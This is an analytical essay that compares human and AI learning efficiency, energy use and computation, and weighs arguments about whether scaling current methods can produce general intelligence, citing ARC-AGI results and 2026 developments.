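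Sutskever offers analogies and anecdotes but no measurements. He says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them, and his company, which has raised $3 billion, stands to gain if new ideas matter more than scale. In the interview, Patel suggests training models on a much wider range of tasks as one possible answer. That could make them more useful without making them better learners, since they would have to generalize less far. In-context learning is a better counterexample, because it lets a model adapt to something new from very little data.

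Experiments support part of the claim. Frank's models learned words much less efficiently than children did, and METR found that models do worse on messy tasks than on neatly specified ones. The grammar results are evidence against an equally large gap in every kind of learning. Comparing adults with current models on a wide range of new skills, given the same instruction and practice, would test the claim much more directly, but nobody has done this yet.

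Sutskever takes people as proof that more efficient learning is possible, though he allows that it might require more computation than expected if neurons do more than researchers think. The proof seems sound, since children do learn from so little, but it doesn't mean that present methods are about to stop improving. GPT-3 was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a child hears, and models have improved greatly since with the same general approach. An inefficient learner can keep getting better as long as it has more data, or enough compute to learn more from the data it has. Poor sample efficiency should matter most where examples are scarce and expensive, such as in a new field of research or the working practices of a single company.

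## How much energy and computation people and machines need

Training a leading AI model takes far more energy than a person's brain uses in its first 20 years. By rough estimates, training xAI's Grok 4 took about 90,000 times as much energy as the brain uses in that time, but only about 800 times as much computation. Both ratios compare the model with one person, but a trained model can serve hundreds of millions of people. On short tasks, a model may already use less energy than a person.

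### The energy of a brain and of a training run

An adult brain needs about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. Over 20 years this adds up to

20 W × 175,000 hours ≈ 3,500 kWh

Northwestern University's *A Long Childhood Feeds the Hungry Human Brain* (2014) reports that a five-year-old's brain uses twice as much glucose, its main fuel, as an adult's. Since that is the peak, the brain's total for 20 years should be below 7,000 kWh. The brain accounts for about a fifth of an adult's energy use, so an adult's whole body uses roughly 17,500 kWh in 20 years.

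Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training energy from the number of hours that its H100 chips ran:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 million kWh

An H100 draws at most 0.7 kW. Multiplying by 2.03 accounts for the other computing hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power-conversion losses, and by 0.75 for average power being lower than peak. The result, 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh), is 88,000 times the energy a human brain uses in 20 years and 18,000 times what the whole body uses in that time.

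xAI's public statements about Grok 4 are often vague, so this estimate could be well off. If the chips did 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million hours, they averaged more than half of their peak speed, which is high for a large run. At a quarter of peak speed, the run would have taken about 700 GWh, or 200,000 times a brain's energy. Other models probably took less than Grok 4. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts recent frontier training at around 10²⁶ FLOP. At Grok 4's estimated efficiency, that would take about 60 GWh, or 18,000 times a brain's energy.

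So the ratio for a final training run is probably between 20,000 and 200,000. Including all research compute could raise it about tenfold, since final runs used a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

### The computation of a brain

A brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can count its FLOP directly. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked instead how many FLOP per second would be enough for a computer to do any task a brain can do, given the right software. His main method counts signals between neurons:

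- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons.
- Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second.
- Reproducing the effect of one signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP.

This gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

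Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second the total is 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Training GPT-3 took about half that total, and training Grok 4 took about 800 times that total.

The gap in computation is smaller than the gap in energy because the brain seems to get more computation from each unit of energy:

energy ratio = computation ratio × (brain's FLOP per joule ÷ chips' FLOP per joule)

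Grok 4's training achieved about 4.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 20 watts would achieve 5 × 10¹³, or 110 times as much. The energy ratio of 88,000 is the product of 110 and roughly 800. Carlsmith's range changes how the energy ratio divides between the two factors:

| Brain's FLOP per second | Total in 20 years | Grok 4's compute as a multiple of it | Brain's advantage in FLOP per joule |
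|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ | 79,000 | 1.1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 6.3 × 10²³ | 790 | 110 |
| 10¹⁷ | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 11,000 |

In the first row, chips are already about as efficient as the brain, and Grok 4 did far more computation. In the last row, Grok 4 did only eight times as much computation as a 20-year-old's brain, on much less efficient hardware.

It is hard to say which row is closest. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* (2025) gives an average firing rate of 4 times a second, which would at least quadruple Carlsmith's numbers. Some detailed models of single neurons imply 10²¹ FLOP per second for the whole brain. At that rate, a 20-year-old's brain would have done over 1,000 times as much computation as Grok 4's training. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a computer might not need to imitate each one. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers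 more convincing.

Carlsmith also estimated the brain's computation from vision. An image classifier working at human speed needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. If matching human vision takes 100 times more, and the task uses between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain's capacity, the whole brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. He calls these percentages "very made-up", so the agreement with his main estimate is only mildly reassuring.

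The gap in computation between models and children is also smaller than the gap in data. Llama 3.1-405B trained on about 120,000 times as many words as a child hears by early adolescence. But if a child's brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does about 1,200 times as much computation per word as the model did in training. Much of that computation goes into seeing and moving rather than learning language. Still, children may need fewer words partly because they do more computation for each one, just as extra compute can partly replace data for models.

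### Where the energy goes

Fetching numbers from memory can take a chip far more energy than doing arithmetic on them. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites estimates that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 0.02 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching them from memory can take 1,300, roughly 64,000 times as much. Grok 4's training used about 2.2 picojoules per FLOP, including cooling. Such a low figure is possible only because a chip uses each number many times after fetching it. In training, for example, it can apply the same parameter to thousands of tokens at once. When a model writes an answer for a single user, the chip reuses each number much less, so companies process many users' requests together.

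The chips use only about 40% of the electricity in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI. The rest goes to other hardware, cooling and power conversion.

Brains also use much of their energy on communication. Gray matter uses 49% of its energy to pass signals across synapses, according to *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025). But synapses both store what the brain has learned and process signals, so the brain has no separate memory to fetch from. It also sends few signals. Quanta Magazine reports that neurons could carry the most information by firing 250 times a second, but carry the most information per unit of energy by firing fewer than 10 times a second.

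Epoch AI finds that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, or 26% for a broader set of chips. Training runs show a similar trend. GPT-3's training used 1.3 GWh, or one joule for every 6.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Grok 4's estimated efficiency is 6.6 times as high, a gain of about 46% a year over five years. If Grok 4's training used 700 GWh, the gain was about 24% a year.

If chips improved by 40% a year, they would close a 110-fold gap in 14 years and an 11,000-fold gap in 28. Physical limits allow this much improvement. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer could do about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP per second on 20 watts, given the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

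Training compute grows fivefold a year while energy efficiency grows only 1.4-fold, so the energy needed for each training run grows about 3.6-fold a year. Unless that changes, the ratio of that energy to what a human brain uses will keep rising.

Energy efficiency has only a small effect on the return on investment, because electricity is a small part of the cost. At the $0.08 to $0.20 per kWh that Epoch AI assumes, the 310 GWh for Grok 4's training costs $25 million to $62 million, or 5% to 13% of Epoch AI's $490 million estimate for the training as a whole. Chips as efficient as a brain would therefore make training only slightly cheaper, unless they also cost less to buy.

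### Altman's comparison with raising a person

Asked about AI's electricity use at an event in New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman replied, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage*. He mentioned 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived. He argued that the fair comparison is between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and that AI has probably caught up by that measure. Industry leaders and sustainability advocates criticized the remark, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

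Grok 4's training used as much energy as 18,000 people's bodies use in 20 years, so food alone doesn't support Altman's point. But raising a person takes much more than food. The United States uses about 81,000 kWh of energy per resident each year, including homes, transport, industry and schools. Over 20 years this comes to 1.6 million kWh, so Grok 4's training took as much energy as raising about 190 Americans. The number would be higher if the figure for Grok 4 included heat lost in power stations, as the American figure does. A more basic objection is that people don't grow up in order to answer questions, and would use most of this energy whether or not AI existed.

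A better argument for AI is that a company can copy a trained model, while every person has to learn from the beginning. ChatGPT had roughly a billion users in June 2026. Divided among that many people, 310 GWh is 0.31 kWh each, about what a brain uses in 16 hours. Even with ten times as much energy for research, each user's share would equal about six days of a brain's energy use. Energy per user is the more useful comparison for deciding whether a model is worth its electricity. But spreading the energy over more users doesn't make the training method more efficient, because producing the first copy takes the same energy however many people use it.

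Including evolution makes the human total enormous. If each of the 100 billion people used 17,500 kWh, together they used over 5 million times as much energy as Grok 4's training. But everyone alive shares that inheritance, just as users share a model. Divided among 8 billion people, it is about 220,000 kWh each, still 1,400 times less than the training run. (Adding the animals that came before humans would raise the total by an unknown amount.)

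The model also depends on human evolution, because people wrote its training text and designed its chips. If evolution counts toward a person's energy use, it should count toward a model's too, and both totals would then be so large that every other difference would be negligible. It seems clearer to leave evolution out of the energy comparison.

### Energy per task

Altman's claim about answering questions is easier to check. The table converts estimates of a model's energy use into the time a 20-watt brain or a 100-watt body takes to use the same amount. The first two estimates come from Google and OpenAI, and the third comes from Ostrovsky. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites the first two, along with an outside estimate for GPT-5.

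| Use | Energy | Brain | Whole body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 43 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute | 12 seconds |
| Reply from a free chatbot, with a share of development | 0.6 Wh | 2 minutes | 22 seconds |
| Long GPT-5 prompt with high reasoning | 33.8 Wh | 1.7 hours | 20 minutes |

Altman is probably right about short answers that would take a person several minutes to write. For long reasoning, whether he is right depends on how long the person would take. Agents use even more energy. *The Carbon Footprint of Coding Agents*, a blog post (Vaughan, 2026), estimates about 2.14 kWh for each code change an agent submits, which is about what a human body uses in 21 hours. The estimate is based on 3.27 hours of chip time per change, but large models run on several chips that many users share, so the true figure could be much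 higher or lower.

These comparisons count all the energy a person uses while doing a task, but most of that energy keeps the person alive. Jamadar and colleagues found that concentrating on a task raises the brain's energy use by only about 5%, or 1 watt. An hour of hard thinking adds about 1 Wh, the same as three average ChatGPT queries, so someone who rests while a chatbot does the task saves almost no energy.

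Studies that compare people and models on the same task disagree about which uses less energy. *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024) found that AI systems emit 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide per page than human writers. It assumes that a person takes 0.8 hours to write a page, and it counts 0.8 hours' worth of the person's yearly emissions toward that page. For an American this comes to 1,400 grams, compared with 2.2 grams for a ChatGPT query, most of which is the query's share of the emissions from training the model. But nearly all of the 1,400 grams comes from things like heating and travel, which continue when the person stops writing. Counting only the writer's laptop leaves 27 grams, about 12 times the figure for ChatGPT. The study also leaves out the work of revising the text, and its ChatGPT figure depends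 on an informal estimate of 10 million queries a day.

For programming, *Comparative Analysis of Carbon Footprint in Manual vs. LLM-Assisted Code Development* (Cheung, Kaul and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite, with coding with a language model having on average about 33 times the carbon footprint of coding by hand. The tasks came from the contest site Codeforces, where problems are short and self-contained, so the result may not apply to ordinary software work. Vaughan cites later research in which models of GPT-4's class emitted 5 to 19 times as much as a human programmer, while smaller models, when they succeeded, emitted close to what a human did.

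The most and least favorable of these results for AI differ by a factor of about 50,000. The tasks and models differ, but much of the spread probably comes from what each study counts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) argues that energy comparisons are meaningful only when researchers state exactly which energy they include. For someone deciding whether to use a model, the relevant amount is the change in total energy use. This includes the energy used for the model's failed attempts and for computers to check its work, minus the energy saved through reduced computer time. It excludes the energy used for the worker's food, heating and upbringing.

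## Whether scaling alone can yield general intelligence

People who argue about whether scaling alone can produce general intelligence often mean different things by "scaling alone" and "general intelligence." Scaling can mean just larger pretraining runs, which were not enough to produce the best models of 2026, since those also depend on reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. It can also mean more compute for all the methods known today, and whether that would be enough is still an open question. The answer also depends on whether general intelligence means doing many things well, replacing people at work, or learning new skills efficiently.

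### What "scaling alone" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings, which allow for different amounts of change:

| Meaning | What grows | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining alone | Model size, text and pretraining compute | Nothing else |
| Known methods | Compute for pretraining, RL and inference | How developers divide compute among existing methods |
| Continued research | All of these | Methods too, through the usual yearly improvements |

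The case for scaling pretraining alone and the case for scaling known methods need separate evidence, as OpenAI's models show. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but was more capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop in compute to OpenAI's decision to scale up the later stages of training on a smaller model. This counts against relying on pretraining alone, but someone who believes in scaling known methods would expect it.

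Which methods count as known depends on the date. Few people in 2020 would have listed RL on long written reasoning as a known method for language models, so someone who predicted then that known methods would suffice can't fully count the reasoning models as a success for that prediction.

The claim about continued research is the easiest of these to defend, and most critics of scaling accept a version of it. They think researchers can build general intelligence but will need a bigger idea than the usual yearly improvements. Nobody has a precise way to tell a bigger idea from an ordinary improvement, but the Transformer, which by one estimate cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 352, was probably a bigger idea.

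### What "general intelligence" can mean

One definition concerns breadth. He (2026), in *tufazip*, quotes the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula, in simplified notation, is

intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected success in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count most, since ten more bits of description cut an environment's weight about a thousandfold. K can't be computed in general, so researchers measure breadth with collections of tests instead.

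OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) economically, as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Revenue gives a rough idea of how far AI is from that. In his February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel puts the world's wages at over $50 trillion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is $68 billion, or 0.14% of that. This share understates the work done, because AI costs less than human labor. If all of that revenue paid for work at 3% of the human cost, the same work would cost about $2.3 trillion in wages, or almost 5% of the total, though much of what customers buy doesn't replace anyone's work.

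François Chollet, the researcher who designed the ARC-AGI tests, proposed a third definition in 2019. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Roughly,

learning efficiency = difficulty of the new skills mastered ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A program that masters chess after millions of games may beat every human player and still score poorly by this definition. Similarly, a company could combine enough separately trained skills to replace most office workers without building an efficient learner.

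### The case that scaling is enough

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). AI researchers have often built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a breakthrough eventually comes from a general method that uses far more computation. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He thinks two methods, search and learning, can use more computation without limit.

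Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after the release of GPT-3, applies a similar idea to neural networks. Its "strong scaling hypothesis" is that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on a large amount of varied data. Gwern contrasts this with a weak version, attributed to DeepMind, in which each part of a brain-like system will need a lot of compute, but researchers still have to invent the parts one by one.

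Amodei calls his version the "Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" and first wrote it down in 2017. He argues that clever techniques matter little and that seven things matter a lot: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, a training goal that can keep scaling, and two conditions for numerical stability. He told Patel that he still believes this and that RL now shows the same kind of scaling as pretraining. Pachocki's related view is that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of text.

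Put together, these views make an argument with five premises:

1. Methods that use more compute keep beating methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
2. More compute keeps lowering a model's loss.
3. A model can reach a very low loss only by learning to reason and to understand the world.
4. What a model learns from broad training carries over to tasks it never practiced.
5. Developers can afford the scale this requires.

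### Compute and its limits

Sutton's history is good evidence against building in human knowledge, but it supports continued research more than it supports keeping any known method. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat hand-built knowledge, and deep learning later beat those statistical methods. Go programs needed learning from self-play as well as search. In both cases, extra compute improved results after someone had found a better way to use it.

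Sutton also gives the falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason for his lesson. But on a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for only about a quarter of the recent growth in training compute. Higher spending accounts for most of the rest, and spending can't grow several-fold a year for decades.

Loss is still falling, according to figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026, but larger runs can lower it only so much further in the next few years. If compute grew fivefold a year for five years from Grok 4's level, it would rise about 3,000-fold. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, that increase would halve the reducible loss twice. Anyone who expects pretraining alone to produce general intelligence by 2030 therefore has to believe that two more halvings will be enough and that developers can find the money and text for those runs.

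### Whether better prediction requires understanding

Gwern gives the most detailed argument for this premise. A model first learns the simple regularities of text, such as which letters are common, then words, then which words go together. Only knowledge or reasoning can prevent the mistakes that remain. For example, a model may have to choose between "he" and "she" in a 73-character sentence about a woman named earlier. Guessing at random adds one bit to its prediction loss, or 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong guess. Errors such as forgetting that a character has died are rarer and add even less on average. Gwern concludes that the last small gains in prediction require the most intelligence, and that a model that predicted text as well as people do would have to understand it.

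Gwern called this argument logically impeccable but never found it fully convincing. It shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but not that training will produce one. Learning the subtle patterns might require more text than exists, or a model might use up its capacity memorizing facts and never learn to reason. Gwern thought GPT-3's success had resolved much of this doubt.

A mistake in Gwern's essay shows how hard it is to link loss to ability. Gwern writes that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.7, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. In nats, the loss fell by a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.7. GPT-3's new abilities therefore came with a smaller improvement in prediction than Gwern thought. This fits the idea that late gains in prediction are valuable, but it also makes the essay's forecasts from loss less reliable.

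The connection between prediction and compression is better established. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Pass, 2026) proves that predicting the next token is equivalent to compressing with a method that preserves the order of its inputs, apart from a small fixed error. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the equivalence fails for compressors in general. For example, suppose a text gives a huge number and then its two prime factors. A compressor can store only the factors and multiply them to recover the number, but a model reading from left to right can't factor the number in any reasonable time.

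Whether compression amounts to intelligence is an empirical question. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used average benchmark scores as a stand-in for intelligence and compared them with how well language models compress text. Pass reports that the two were highly correlated. But a program can compress well without being very capable. Pass took second place in a long-running compression contest with a Transformer of only 163 million parameters, which reduced a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million. That is 0.84 bits per byte, not far above the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern gives for people. The Wikipedia file contains a lot of repetitive markup, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but such a close result from a small network is a reason not to treat a compression score as a measure of understanding.

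OpenAI's reasoning models are a bigger problem for the compressor view, because o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but is far more capable. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that written reasoning does not lower a model's loss. Pachocki can reply that RL only draws out capabilities the model gained in pretraining. Even if that is true, pretraining alone is not enough to produce the behavior people want. Mowshowitz says that loss misses at least half the picture.

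According to overfeed.news, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Its unreleased model of November 2026 had a loss of 0.732, so at the pace of 2026 OpenAI would reach 0.70 in early 2027. This prediction is a weak test of OpenAI's view unless the company says in advance what those abilities are.

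### Whether abilities carry over

Amodei's evidence for the fourth premise comes from the first GPT models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a wide range of web pages and could do things nobody had trained it for, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough estimate of the next price. Amodei told Patel that RL is broadening in the same way, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks, and that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over to others.

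Amodei put the chance of what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" at 90% within ten years and about 50% within one to three years. Part of his remaining doubt concerns tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel.

The Big Blob hypothesis is also hard to refute. Two of its seven items are the quality of data and the choice of training goal, and improving either takes research. If a new training goal proved essential, Amodei could count it as one more goal that scales, while a critic could count it as the idea that scaling was missing. The hypothesis is therefore more a claim about what kind of research matters than about whether research is necessary.

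### World models

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack a good world model, an internal model that lets a system plan by predicting what would happen after each possible action. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed training systems to predict an abstract description of what comes next, since most detail in a video or a scene is unpredictable and irrelevant. He has also argued that errors build up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 5,000-token answer would be right less than 1% of the time.

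The argument about errors mostly doesn't hold for reasoning models, which often get long answers right because they can notice a mistake and go back. There is also some evidence that they build world models. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs Chollet's tests, describes how the model worked out the rules of unfamiliar games, wrote them down as logical statements, and invented its own shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves.

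Those games take place on simple grids that change only when the player moves. The physical world is more complex and changes constantly, so LeCun's objection is much stronger there. *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a set of notes on Patel's and Sutskever's views, summarizes Patel's related point that people can control robot hardware remotely after very little practice, while AI developers seem to need data from thousands of homes to teach a robot to wash dishes. If general intelligence is defined to include physical work, this is good evidence that something is still missing.

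### Reliability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks suit jobs where a rough answer is enough but are dangerous where a rare mistake has serious consequences. He recommends combining them with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules, as ordinary programs do.

Scaling has made models more reliable, as the growth of time horizons shows. A developer can also sometimes get a reliable result from an unreliable model. If a model's proofs are right 1% of the time and a program rejects every wrong one, 500 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one correct proof. But few jobs have such a checker, and a high test score doesn't guarantee reliable service. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) describes users reporting failures by a model with a perfect score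 on one of Chollet's tests.

Experiments with hybrids, which combine neural networks with other methods, have gone well. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a puzzle solver with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. The solver and the neural system that had won the previous year's contest did better together than either did alone.

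Whether such results support Marcus depends on how one classifies a language model that writes and runs its own programs. He could call it a hybrid because it uses symbols to check its work. A supporter of scaling could answer that the model learned to program from data, so nobody built those symbols in. The two sides may disagree more about who predicted what works than about what works.

### The age of research

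Ilya Sutskever divides recent history into an age of research before 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and a new age of research since then. According to *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, he expects a hundredfold increase in scale to make some difference but not to transform what models can do, partly because there is only one internet to learn from. He also thinks models generalize much worse than people.

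OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply a few months after Sutskever said this, so pretraining was not exhausted. But Greg Brockman attributed the first model in that decline to two years of research, which is roughly what Sutskever said progress would require. The 2026 results therefore weaken the case for his pessimism about pretraining, but they don't show that larger runs alone would have been enough.

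### Learning on the job

Sutton himself has become one of the best-known skeptics of language models. Patel, who interviewed him in 2025, paraphrases him as objecting that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars of data, or specially built practice environments, to learn to use a spreadsheet or a web browser. The objection is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, which says that AI should be able to discover things as people do, not simply contain what people have already discovered. Language models learn from human text, which is full of such discoveries.

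Amodei agrees that models need far more data than people and calls this a puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, since a model starts from random numbers and a baby doesn't. He also says that Anthropic builds practice environments to give the model enough variety to generalize, as happened with text, rather than to teach every skill separately.

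Patel's own objection is more practical. His video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's preferences. A model can pick the best clips from a transcript at about seven out of ten, but he has no way to help it improve over time as he would with a new employee. He also sees a contradiction in AI companies teaching models office software in advance. There is little point in doing so if models will soon learn like people, and if they won't, AGI is not close. *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm* gives his example of a biologist who has to recognize a type of cell in one laboratory's images. A person can learn this at work without anyone building a training program for it.

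Amodei replied that a model can learn a great deal from its context, the text it is given. A coding agent reads a company's code in minutes and doesn't need six months to get used to it. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code contains most of what a new programmer needs to know. The size of the context also matters. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which takes 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so even an employee who did nothing but read would get through about 20 contexts of that size.

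Agents can partly overcome this limit by keeping notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that learn unfamiliar games without any change to the model's parameters. They try a few moves at a time and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, which they can consult after the context has filled up. This is a limited form of learning on the job, over hours instead of months. In February 2026, Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving learning over months within a year or two, but that AI could earn trillions of dollars without it. If he is right about the revenue, on-the-job learning matters less for the economic definition of general intelligence than for Chollet's.

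### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure learning instead of knowledge. In the first two versions, a system sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize says people can solve all of the games.

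Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results of this year's contests, in which systems run offline on limited hardware. The table adds OpenAI's models, which had no such limits:

| Test and system | Score |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, winner of the 2025 contest | 24.03% |
| ARC-AGI-2, winner of the 2026 contest | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3, winner of the 2026 contest | 72.56% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with the standard setup | 62.7% |
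| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra with the provider's setup | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6.2 Astra with the provider's setup | 100% |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores to the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found how much this difference matters, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at simple puzzle games, since it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but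 GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

The provider's harness seems to give the fairer comparison with people, who also remember why they made their last move. But the size of the gap shows that a benchmark score can depend as much on the engineering around a model as on the model itself.

GPT-6 Astra is now more efficient than people by one measure, the number of actions it takes. On 96% of the levels, it used fewer actions than the median person tested. With the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for about $48,000 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,000. Maximum effort cost less, despite the extra thinking, because the model needed fewer moves.

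ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Counting moves measures only the experience gained during a game. Chollet's measure of efficiency also counts prior knowledge and earlier experience, and a model has trained on trillions of tokens of text before its first move. Amodei treats that text as the model's equivalent of evolution, and on that view GPT-6 Astra learns these games more efficiently than most people. If the text counts as experience, the model is still far less efficient than they are. The test can't show which view is right, because it starts after training has ended.

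Other results also suggest caution in interpreting the scores. A symbolic program with no neural network solved an eighth of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles almost for free, so some of the puzzles require less general intelligence than they seem to. ARC Prize describes its tests as measuring the gap that remains between AI and AGI, and makes a harder version as models improve, so a perfect score closes only the gap that one version measures.

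The contest results mainly support continued research. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 nearly quadrupled in a year. Frieder's system reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest chips for 12 hours. It relied on an open model with 176 billion parameters, so it benefited from someone else's large training run. But Frieder found no single component that explained its success and credited many choices of design, inference and training.

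### What AI researchers thought in 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, most of them academics, for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Seventy-six percent said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

This is evidence that belief in scaling was a minority view among researchers outside the leading companies. It is weaker evidence about any one of the claims, because respondents could read "current AI approaches" as pretraining alone or as every method in use. Someone who expected ordinary research to produce AGI within a few years could also have answered "unlikely". The respondents also answered before most of the results of 2026.

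### The results of 2026

Mathematics has changed the most. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, while the previous record for a full year was four. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI's results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so AI was doing more than searching for counterexamples.

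These results refute the strongest doubts about this family of methods. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, a skeptical essay from the GPT-3 era, predicted that bigger models would get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. This was badly wrong about language models in general, but it is harder to judge as a forecast about pretraining alone, since the models that solved these problems also had RL and long reasoning. The proofs support known methods by showing how far RL and inference can go when an answer can be checked. But OpenAI and Anthropic were improving their methods at the same time, so the proofs don't show that known methods were enough.

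Proving theorems is also weak evidence of breadth. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. If the chasm keeps growing, more RL compute will produce systems that are superhuman in mathematics and programming but unreliable in jobs where nobody can score the result quickly. Amodei said he could not rule out this outcome, which would weaken the case that known methods can reach general intelligence, under either the broad or the economic definition.

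*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is evidence in the other direction. Researchers often call the ability to choose good experiments "taste", which sounds hard to train. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Claude used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task, and this efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. However, the tasks had results that could be scored, and people chose the questions. Models did poorly when METR had them design new AI evaluations, a task with no obvious score.

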